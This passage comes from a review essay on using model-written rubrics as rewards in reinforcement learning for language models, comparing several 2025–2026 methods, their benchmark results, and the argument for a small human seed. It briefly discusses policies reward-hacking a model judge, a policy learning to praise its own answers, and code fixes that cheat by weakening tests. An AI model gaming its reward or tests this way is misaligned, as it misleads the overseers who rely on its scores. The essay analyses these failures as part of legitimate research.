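Li and colleagues used the rubrics for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest rubric score if it scored above 0.6. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate about 30,000 of these answers. For reinforcement learning, they used the weighted average of the verdicts as the reward.

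| Qwen3-14B | HealthBench | ArenaHard V2 (chat) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 44.4 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 66.2 | 65.6 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.3 | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen's own chat version | 46.7 | 21.0 | 51.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced 43.4 of the 46.5 points gained on HealthBench. Fine-tuning beforehand added the other 3.1, though it added 8.8 in chat. The HealthBench gain looks large partly because it is measured from the base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant and scored 0.1 at 4 billion parameters. Qwen's own chat version is a fairer comparison, and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 19.5 points higher.

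Most of the gain did not depend on the three-stage pipeline. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one pass, it scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the principles and sample answers raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. They also rewrote the rubrics for the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which raised the trained policy's score from 47.7 to 62.1. The prompts stayed the same, but much newer models replaced GPT-4o, and the result for GPT-5.1's single drafts suggests that the newer models account for a large part of the improvement. If so, that would strengthen the case for generated rubrics, because they would improve with each new model even if no one worked on the procedure.

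Li and colleagues' decision to leave out criteria that penalise mistakes is harder to defend. They did so because training with those criteria gave 63.2 on HealthBench, a result they attribute to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. That may be right, but without such criteria a medical rubric can't penalise dangerous advice, and physicians considered these penalties important enough to include throughout HealthBench.

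### Redundant and misaligned criteria

A generated rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the better answer. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. Tied scores may partly explain why the second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing.

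When GPT-4o saw eight sample answers before writing each rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. But on a larger set of choices made by users of the website Chatbot Arena, rubrics written this way still lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.1% without a rubric to 64.7%.

Shen and colleagues' remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a rubric.
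2. A judge checks each criterion against the sample answers. If more than two answers satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it down into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over answers from GPT-4o.
4. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The decomposition and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
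6. A formula sets the weights, giving less to criteria whose verdicts tend to go together.

On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Whether more criteria help depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better answer by an average margin μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Shen and colleagues derive this limit on the chance that the rubric picks the wrong answer:

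P(error) ≤ exp( −(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

The fraction on the right acts as the number of independent criteria. If ρ is zero, it equals m, and every new criterion makes an error less likely. If ρ is 0.2, seven criteria count as about 3.2 independent ones and twenty count as 4.2, and the total can't exceed 5 however many are added. This assumes that μ is positive, meaning that each criterion favours better answers, which the filter in step 3 is supposed to guarantee.

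The weights in step 6 are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a vector of ones. Because Σ describes only how the scores vary together, no one has to label which answers are better. If two criteria are nearly identical and a third is unrelated, and all have equal variance, the weights are about 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of about 1.41 instead of 2, so the formula reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

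GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the Chatbot Arena choices with the full method, compared with 70.0% and 71.2% with equal weights. Training Llama 3.1 8B with the full method on 4,000 prompts from real conversations raised its score on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, from 67.0 to 71.1. It left the model's safety score about the same, at 70.9 compared with 70.1 before. Training with ordinary generated rubrics left the BiGGen Bench score at 66.9 and lowered the safety score to 61.0. Shen and colleagues also report that the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier methods, but these percentages aren't comparable because each method measures the reward with its own rubrics.

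The filter in step 3 assumes that a stronger model's answers are better. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that strong models' judgments often match people's, and note that supervision by a stronger model is standard practice. They also concede that people sometimes prefer caution, brevity, an admission of uncertainty or a refusal, and advise developers to replace the filter or turn it off where these preferences matter. Someone has to decide where they matter, which puts some human judgment back into the process.

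An independent test was less encouraging. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reran the equal-weights version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the rubric writer and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Over nine sets of answer pairs, it averaged 71.6%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one go. It gained almost 11 points on JudgeBench's reasoning questions but lost almost 10 on safety. The safety loss would make sense if the filter discards criteria about caution, but the paper didn't test that explanation.

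### Criteria that only look useful

Models are unreliable at finding bad criteria by reading a rubric. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and asked two other models which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 15%. When they compared answers written to satisfy each version, DeepSeek was right 91% of the time and Gemini 76%.

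*Rubrics on Trial* judges a criterion by its effect on answers. The method starts with an empty rubric. A model proposes a new criterion, or a way to split an existing one, and writes an answer that satisfies it and the rest of the rubric. The model then edits that answer as little as possible so that it fails the new criterion. The method rejects the criterion unless a model comparing the two answers prefers the unedited one.

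This check is too lenient by itself, because cutting something out of an answer often leaves the rest incomplete. Yang and colleagues describe a question that asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, with a proposed criterion that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. An answer that does so looks better than the edited version, which has lost its reasoning and says only "Answer: (C)". But the criterion is unnecessary, since a good answer can simply note that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

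So the method adds a check in the opposite direction. A model writes the best answer it can without satisfying the criterion, then edits the answer to satisfy it. The method keeps the criterion only if this edit also improves the answer. In the example, the edit doesn't improve the answer, so the method drops the criterion. A rubric goes through at most ten rounds of proposals.

The resulting rubrics identified the better answer 79.2% of the time on average, about eight points more than rubrics written in a single draft. Accuracy was 76.1% with only the check that removes the criterion from an answer, and 77.3% with only the check that adds it. The benefit in training varied. On Arena-Hard, adjusted for style, Qwen3-4B scored 72.2 before training, 73.6 after training with single-draft rubrics and 74.8 with the tested ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained more on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, rising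 from 29.1 to 31.9 with single-draft rubrics and to 38.5 with the tested ones.

The tests still differ from training, because the test answers come from a model that is meant to write well while meeting the criterion, whereas a policy in training is rewarded only for the judge's approval. Yang and colleagues prove that their comparison ranks rubrics correctly if training changes the policy only as much as needed to satisfy the rubric, but that assumption fails when the policy has found a shortcut.

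### Criteria without facts behind them

Some criteria are vague because the model doesn't know enough to be specific. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the model do research before it writes the criteria. In the first stage, an agent (a model that can use tools) searches for information over several rounds, up to a fixed limit, with each search building on earlier results. It looks for what a good answer must include and for common mistakes. The second stage turns this research into short criteria, each traceable to something the agent found. All the criteria have equal weight, so the reward is the share that the answer satisfies.

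Training on only 1,000 prompts, with rubrics that GPT-5 had researched, raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, from 69.9 to 73.7. But the main experiment compares rubrics researched by different models, so it can't show how much the searching contributed. A criterion may also be traced to a source that is wrong.

For programming tasks, the missing facts are usually in the code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a software repository for up to 30 turns and then write a rubric for fixing a bug in it. The criteria cover whether a fix is minimal and in the right place, meets the stated requirements, avoids cheating (by weakening a test, for example), and is likely to run properly. GPT-5 then graded proposed fixes without running them.

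This experiment used the rubric to choose among answers, not to train a model. For each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote 16 fixes, and the rubric was used to select one. Hidden tests then checked whether the selected fix worked.

| How the fix was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| By tests an agent wrote and ran | 33.6 | 49.0 |
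| By direct rating, without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| By rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics beat direct rating by 3.5 to 4 points. Some of that lead may come from Claude having seen the repository, which the direct rater did not. But another method, which gave Claude the same access and had it write a reference fix for comparison, did worse than the rubrics, scoring 35.0 and 49.6.

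A rubric that is good enough to rank fixes may still be too strict for training. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at fixes that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 labelled 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, for instance because the fix missed the root cause of the bug. It labelled the other 46% as unhelpful, often because they required one particular solution or repeated another criterion. Penalizing fixes for such unhelpful reasons during training would teach a policy to avoid working code. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that people could refine these rubrics.

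Documents that experts have already written are another source of facts. Li and colleagues point to ResearchQA, which takes its questions and rubrics from academic survey articles in 75 fields. *GAPS* applies the same approach to clinical guidelines. This provides expert knowledge without paying an expert for each rubric, but it is limited to what experts have written down.

### Prompts that are too open

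It is hard to write a good rubric for some prompts. "Explain machine learning" has so many acceptable answers that the criteria will either be vague or penalize good answers for covering different topics. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a project from Amazon and Georgia Tech, changes the prompt as well as the rubric.

Simply asking a model to make a prompt more specific often backfires. One user asked what testosterone levels are safe for men. The rewritten prompt asked for the upper limit of the normal range according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline, and one criterion required the figure 916 ng/dL. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric couldn't rank them. Zhang and colleagues describe such rewrites as inventing sources. But the society did publish a testosterone guideline in 2018, so the problem here seems to be that the question tests the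 policy's recall of a number.

Their own method begins with answers from four "teacher" models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model extracts key points from these answers, selects one or two, and writes a scenario in which the policy has to work them out. The testosterone question becomes a case about an Olympic powerlifter whose level is 1,450 ng/dL. A validation step discards scenarios that reveal the answer or contradict themselves.

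A model then compares a teacher's answer with the policy's and writes criteria, especially for content that the policy left out. As far as possible, each criterion contains the facts needed to check it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is better than "explains accurately why water expands", because it gives the judge the correct explanation. Finally, a filter keeps only the prompts and rubrics where the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50% before training. In the powerlifter case, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the sampled answers.

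On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, Qwen2.5-32B scored 71.0 before reinforcement learning and 76.5 after training with QUBRIC. Training with generated rubrics on the original prompts lowered the score to 68.6. Removing parts of the method also had large effects:

| Version of QUBRIC | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.5 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| Criteria written from the teacher's answer alone | 71.1 |
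| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |

Two of these versions left the policy worse than before training, and a third had almost no effect. These results support the view that the faults have engineering solutions, but they also show how easily a developer can get the engineering wrong.

The method also has drawbacks. The policy is trained on exam-style cases with a definite answer, while the man who asked about safe testosterone levels presumably wanted general advice. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy got slightly worse at following strict formatting instructions, falling from 84.0 to 82.3 on IFEval. But it improved by an average of 6.3 points on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that differ from anything in its training data, so it seems to have learned more than how to handle the rewritten cases.

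### Are the gains just distillation?

In these results, the model writing the rubrics is usually much stronger than the policy, so the rubrics may be an indirect form of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. For example, if GPT-5.1 writes a criterion saying that a patient needs a certain test, the policy learns to recommend that test. This is still useful for training a good small model. But it would weaken the claim that models can write rubrics for any purpose, because a company training the strongest model has no stronger one to write them.

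Some evidence supports this objection. In Shen and colleagues' JudgeBench experiment, rubrics based on sample answers from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for rubrics based on samples from GPT-4o alone. Many JudgeBench questions concern mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so a sample answer from Gemini may contain the solution, which GPT-4o could then get from the rubric. The reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards* seem to have played a similar role. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that rubrics by more capable authors are better at selecting code fixes.

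Zhang and colleagues reply that they use the teachers' answers to construct evaluation targets, "not for distillation". The policy never imitates the teachers' text, but it earns points for adding content that a teacher included and it had left out, so it still moves towards the teacher's answers.

Li and colleagues' results suggest a better reply. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, while GPT-5 scored 67.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the model's rubric writers, scored 49.3. The model couldn't have outscored its teachers by copying them. However, it scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 90.8. It clearly didn't become better at science than its teachers, so it may have learned to write the kind of thorough answer that scores well on HealthBench.

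The most direct test is to let the policy write its own rubrics. Mei and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter model research and write the rubrics for one round of training, then repeated the process with the improved model. Every version started from the same checkpoint, which had learned to use search tools from 1,000 examples generated by a larger Qwen model. The figures below are averages over three benchmarks of research tasks and three of multiple-choice questions.

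| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The benchmarks' own rubrics | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy itself, one round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy itself, three rounds | 49.4 | 73.0 |

On multiple-choice questions, the policy's own rubrics worked at least as well as those from the stronger models, so the improvement there can't be distillation from GPT-5 or Gemini. On research tasks, one round with GPT-5's rubrics gained 2.9 points, while one round with the policy's own gained 0.3. A stronger author therefore seems to matter most for open-ended work, where developers most need rubrics. The differences are small and come from single models without error bars, but they fit the idea that a model has trouble writing criteria for content it hasn't learned.

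The generated rubrics matched the benchmarks' own, which Mei and colleagues describe as written by experts. But two of the four sources appear to be the medical and scientific sets from *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose rubrics were written by OpenAI's models. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how generated rubrics compare with expert ones.

Self-written rubrics also stop working if the process goes on too long. When Mei and colleagues deliberately kept training a 30-billion-parameter model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and the training signal disappeared in the fifth. One warning sign was the share of rewards close to 0 or 1, which exceeded their safety threshold a round before the collapse.

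### Models grading models

HealthBench, BiGGen Bench, ArenaHard and ResearchQA also use a language model to grade answers, in most cases against a rubric. As with *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policies may therefore have learned only how to get high scores from a model with a checklist.

Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and the results on them are mostly positive. Reinforcement learning with Li and colleagues' rubrics put Qwen3-14B about seven points ahead of Qwen's own chat version on GPQA-Diamond. QUBRIC raised its policy's score from 64.5 to 68.8 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, while training on the original prompts left it at 64.7. Fixes chosen using Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics passed hidden tests more often. These gains are hard to explain as flattery of a judge, but the tests measure only correctness. Rubrics are used instead of answer keys to assess other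 qualities, such as whether a medical answer is clear, complete and suitably cautious.

HealthBench comes closer to that question, because physicians wrote its criteria even though a model applies them. The evidence there is mixed. Li and colleagues' policy improved greatly with a plain weighted sum as the reward, but the same kind of reward made Qwen3-4B much worse in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This may be partly because Li and colleagues started with a base model that had almost everything to learn about answering patients, while Qwen3-4B was already fairly good and had more room to get worse.

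The human evaluations that come with these methods mostly test whether the judge applies criteria as a person would, which doesn't show that the criteria are worth having. Li and colleagues compared people's verdicts with those of several models on 940 criteria and found substantial agreement for judges with 30 billion parameters or more (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts, and the models agreed with them 75% to 86% of the time. The annotators could see the models' verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them.

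Shen and colleagues come closer to testing the criteria themselves, since their rubrics helped GPT-4o predict which of two answers a Chatbot Arena user had preferred. But these were ordinary users, so a rubric that predicts their choices well could still leave out what a specialist would look for.

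## The argument for a small human seed

Language models rarely write rubrics without any human help. Li and colleagues gave theirs a list of principles for good criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues gave theirs reference answers. The third approach deliberately limits human help to a seed, such as a set of principles, some example rubrics or a batch of preference labels, which models extend into as many rubrics as training requires. The argument for this approach rests more on how it scales to many prompts than on the quality of any one rubric.

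### The bitter lesson

The main premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available within a few years, and programs that can use it overtake the rest.

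Most chess researchers had built human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton argues that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but later held progress back, and that the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

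This is a generalisation from history, and Sutton picked the examples. He grants that human knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one isn't spent on the other, and because hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

### Applying it to rubrics

This section gives a rough reconstruction of the argument for a seed, since researchers have published parts of it but apparently not the whole.

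1. In the long run, methods that improve with more computation outlast methods that depend on human knowledge.
2. If people write a rubric for every prompt, human labour grows in proportion to the training data.
3. Training on open-ended tasks will need far more prompts than it uses today.
4. So rubric writing can keep up only if the human part shrinks to a seed that models extend.

The argument depends on the third premise, because if a few thousand prompts are enough, a developer can just pay experts to write the rubrics.

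Several researchers come close to the second premise. Liu, Xu and colleagues, who built a large rubric collection called OpenRubrics, say that a key challenge is producing rubrics that are both reliable and scalable. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* similarly notes that benchmarks for AI agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one, and concludes that developers will have to generate the rest. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), in which the policy acts as its own judge, suggests that generated rubrics might match or surpass expert ones and so allow further scaling, but leaves testing this to future work.

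*RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human ones, comes closest to addressing human seeds. The method that recovered the largest share of the human criteria, 53.8%, started from high-level criteria that people had curated. *RubricBench* takes this as a sign that "even minimal human priors" are necessary for now. That is a reasonable guess, but the method may have done best for other reasons.

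The four steps are only reasons to keep the human part small, and the bitter lesson, taken alone, is a reason to remove it entirely. A human seed is worth keeping because a prompt doesn't fully determine what a good answer is. For instance, someone has to decide how cautious a medical answer should be, however much computation is available.

### Three meanings of "small"

"A small amount of human input" can mean a little for each prompt, a fixed amount for each domain, or a fixed amount overall.

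Each new prompt needs its own reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets, which let them generate rubrics "without costly human annotation". On Scale AI's website, they present the method as a way to "distill, scale, and apply" experts' knowledge. But if an expert has to write the reference answer for each new prompt, the expert's work has only moved from writing rubrics to writing answers.

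*EvoRS* (2026) requires something closer to a fixed amount of human labour for each domain. For creative writing and roleplay, its rubric generator proposes criteria from a seed instruction and representative examples. An audit on small batches of answers then removes criteria that are vague, overlap with others or fail to separate good answers from bad ones, and the cycle repeats until the rubrics are stable. The roleplay training set has 5,000 prompts, and the same instruction could serve 50,000. However, human labour would again grow with the number of prompts if people had to audit every prompt-specific rubric.

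A fixed amount overall would be something like the list of principles in Constitutional AI, applied to every task.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose writing a full rubric takes 17.7 minutes, the clinicians' pace in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, and lightly checking a generated one takes one minute. A seed for one domain takes 40 hours of expert work, and the prompts cover 20 domains. A single seed for all domains takes 100 hours. All of these figures except the clinicians' pace are invented, and the calculation leaves out the model's costs.

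| Prompts | Full rubric by hand | One minute per prompt | Seed for each of 20 domains | One seed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 295 hours | 17 hours | 800 hours | 100 hours |
| 100,000 | 29,500 hours | 1,667 hours | 800 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 million | 2,950,000 hours | 166,667 hours | 800 hours | 100 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, writing 10 million rubrics by hand would occupy 1,475 people for a year. A one-minute check of each rubric cuts the work by a factor of almost 18, but the hours still grow in proportion to the number of prompts. The hours stay constant only in the last two columns. With these numbers, though, experts could write about 2,700 complete rubrics in the time it takes to prepare 20 domain seeds, so seeds would save no time on a project with fewer prompts than that.

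The result also depends on what counts as a domain. Suicide risk could be part of a medicine domain or a domain of its own. If each seed covers only 1,000 prompts, 10 million prompts need 10,000 seeds and 400,000 hours of work, more than twice as many hours as the one-minute check. So a fixed amount of work per domain keeps labour down only if most new prompts fall into domains that already have a seed.

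### Goals and methods

One objection to using Sutton's essay this way is that his examples concern how programs solve problems, while a rubric states what counts as solving one. People gave the 1997 chess program the rule that checkmate wins the game, just as programmers write many of the unit tests that check code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls rubrics "prompted specifications", which groups them with the rules of chess rather than with methods for playing it.

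Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models, makes a similar distinction in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025). He writes that games have clear desired outcomes, while investment memos, legal briefs and therapy don't, and experts often disagree about what a good result would be. He sees rubrics as a way to learn from those opinions. On this view, an expert who writes a rubric is supplying the goal, and the bitter lesson is no reason for experts to stop writing them.

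The objection is right about some criteria but not others, because prompt-specific rubrics often describe how to build an answer as well as what it should achieve. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, recommending about 150 mEq is a goal, but applying a particular formula and showing the steps that lead to 780 mEq are parts of a method. A policy that found the right dose in a better way, and met all the other criteria, would lose 1.7 of the 5.3 points and score 0.68. Sutton warns against something very close to this when he writes that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run.

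A language model wrote that rubric, so leaving out experts doesn't remove the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues found that many of the unhelpful criteria in generated rubrics for code also required one particular solution. Models learn their ideas about method largely from human text, and a model that writes rubrics can pass these ideas on at a much larger scale than any expert.

Deleting every criterion about method would go too far, because users sometimes need to see the method. A doctor who asks about a dose, for example, may want to see the calculation and check it. A useful test for a criterion is whether the user would still want it met if the answer were already correct without it.

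The distinction between goals and methods also does not affect the second premise. People wrote the rules of Go once, and those rules can score any number of games. But a unit test normally serves one programming problem, and a prompt-specific rubric serves one prompt, so even a rubric that states only goals takes new work for each prompt. The argument for a seed is therefore safer if it rests on the fact that labour grows with the number of prompts and uses Sutton's history only as support.

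### The ceiling on human judgment

Sutton has since made a more radical argument with David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to human judgment in the reward itself. If an expert decides whether health advice is good before anyone has followed it, the reward is based on what they call human prejudgement. They think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the policy can't discover strategies the expert fails to appreciate.

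They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from changes in a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate tasted good. An expert who has only read the recipe is prejudging the cake.

A language model grading with a rubric also judges an answer without seeing what happens when someone follows it. The objection therefore applies to model judges as much as human ones, and to a seed as much as a complete expert rubric. Extending the seed produces more judgments but adds no information about what happened when someone took the advice. Silver and Sutton also expect an agent to outgrow any static procedure for generating training data as it gets stronger, which would include a seed that models extend once before training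 begins.

They do leave room for a little human input. In the system they sketch, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then helps to adjust how the network selects and combines these signals. In this way, they write, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". This is not quite an endorsement of rubric seeds, because the human data here guides the choice among measurements of the world, while a rubric seed guides a model's judgments about text.

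Their example from mathematics has the same limitation. AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by interacting with a formal proving system that could check whether each proof was valid. No comparable program can check whether a generated rubric contains the right criteria.

Silver and Sutton are probably right that a ceiling exists, but it only matters once a policy gets near it. As DistressBench showed, models still often fail criteria that clinicians already know, so they have plenty of room to improve before then. Many consequences are also too slow, private or dangerous to learn from, such as deaths among people using a crisis chatbot. Foody expects AI systems to learn eventually from real-world results such as pupils' test scores, but thinks they will always need human guidance along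 the way.

In another reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that agents trained on experience could become very powerful, but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare. If that is right, the small human part may take little time and still be the hardest part of the system to get right.

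### Mistakes in the seed

A shared seed also changes how errors spread. Suppose one physician in ten wrongly penalises answers that admit uncertainty. If physicians write the rubrics separately and share the work equally, this mistake affects about a tenth of the prompts, and other rubrics may reward the opposite. If the mistake is in the seed, it can affect every prompt, and adding more prompts won't dilute it. Similarly, Li and colleagues' decision to leave out criteria that penalise mistakes shaped about 110,000 rubrics. The seed's phrasing could matter too, since *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* points out that a rubric's wording and format can change the judge's scores.

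On the other hand, a shared seed is easy to correct. When He and colleagues found that their policy had learned to praise its own answers, they added two criteria to every rubric. A developer who finds a mistake in a seed can fix it once and regenerate the rubrics, but fixing it in 100,000 expert rubrics would mean editing each one.

People can look for mistakes in the rubrics by auditing a random sample, which doesn't have to grow with the training set. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of rubrics with a given fault to within about five percentage points, whether there are 100,000 rubrics or 10 million. But it has about a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects one rubric in a thousand, which would be 10,000 rubrics out of 10 million. An audit therefore suits the broad errors that a seed is most likely to spread, but is much less useful for finding errors confined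 to one rare condition.

There are omissions that no audit by generalists can catch. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Foody says that the right approach to many legal problems exists only in experts' heads. A model can't extend a seed to cover knowledge that is in neither the seed nor the model's training data. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, raises a deeper problem, citing Kant's view that taste is what no rubric can capture. Foody answers that people with taste could choose the better of two answers instead. That would favour a seed of preference labels over a written list of principles, at least for poetry.

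### Whether people are too expensive

Human labour grows with the number of prompts, but this is only a problem if developers can't afford it. At $100 an hour, rubrics for 10 million prompts would cost $295 million. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks and a grader scores them. Foody says that tens of thousands of people are working on Mercor's platform at any given time, so 1,475 full-time rubric writers is a plausible number, though it might not be if they all had to be specialists such as cardiologists.

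Mercor has an obvious interest in the answer, but its economic argument is sound, though limited. Mercor (2025) compares the repeated cost of filing tax returns with the one-time cost of teaching a model to file them. In the podcast, Foody defends paying poets $150 an hour by arguing that models can apply what they learn across billions of users. So the fair comparison is between the price of a rubric and the value of the better model, and where a bad answer could kill someone, the expert's fee may be small relative to that value.

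Expanding the supply of training environments takes more than money. The people Epoch AI interviewed about these environments said that managing a growing number of task builders and checking their work was a major obstacle.

How much this matters depends on the third premise, that training will need far more prompts. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, solving them would take a person about six years of continuous work. Mechanize, which builds training environments, expects that using as much computation for reinforcement learning as developers now use for initial training would require enough tasks to occupy one person for about 10,000 years. If each task took an hour, that would be about 88 million tasks. At the clinicians' pace, writing rubrics for all of them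 would occupy almost 13,000 people for a year and cost $2.6 billion. This is an extrapolation from one model, and hour-long tasks would probably need longer rubrics.

There is also evidence against the premise. Mei and colleagues got measurable gains from 1,000 prompts, and Foody claims that reinforcement learning needs far less data than earlier training methods. Nobody yet knows how many open-ended prompts are enough, so this premise is the weakest in the argument.

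Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, raises a different doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argues that building skills into models beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves. He is writing about training environments, but the argument could apply to rubrics, in which case a human seed might also be temporary. Still, a new employee who learns quickly has to find out what the employer considers good work, and so would such a model.

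### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a small human input should improve generated rubrics noticeably, and each further hour of expert work should add less. A developer could test this by training the same policy on the same prompts four times. A model would write the rubrics in the first three runs, with no expert input, 40 hours of it, and 400 hours of it. Experts would write every rubric in the fourth. Most of the gain should come from the first 40 hours. If each run instead produced a substantially better policy than the one before, the experts would be contributing something that a seed can't replace.

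If the seed stays fixed, more prompts and stronger rubric-writing models should continue to improve the policy. The score on the generated rubrics can't confirm this, because a policy can raise it by reward hacking. The test has to use criteria from experts who didn't contribute to the seed or, better still, real consequences. If those measures level off early while the training score keeps rising, the likely causes are errors in the seed, a policy that has learned to exploit the judge, or the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

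The advantage of expert rubrics over seeded ones should also shrink with each generation of models. Sutton expects methods built on human knowledge to do better at first, so an experiment that favors expert rubrics today wouldn't refute the argument. But if their advantage stayed the same over several generations of models, that would count heavily against it.

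## Methods that extend a small human input

Several systems already turn a small human input into many rubrics. They differ mainly in what people supply: written principles, part of the rubrics, choices between answers, comments on drafts, or finished work. Only some of these inputs have to grow with the number of prompts.

### Principles and core rubrics

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach to train a major model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and was released in July 2025. For tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing, Moonshot had K2 judge its own answers against a short set of rubrics. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this method a self-critique rubric reward.

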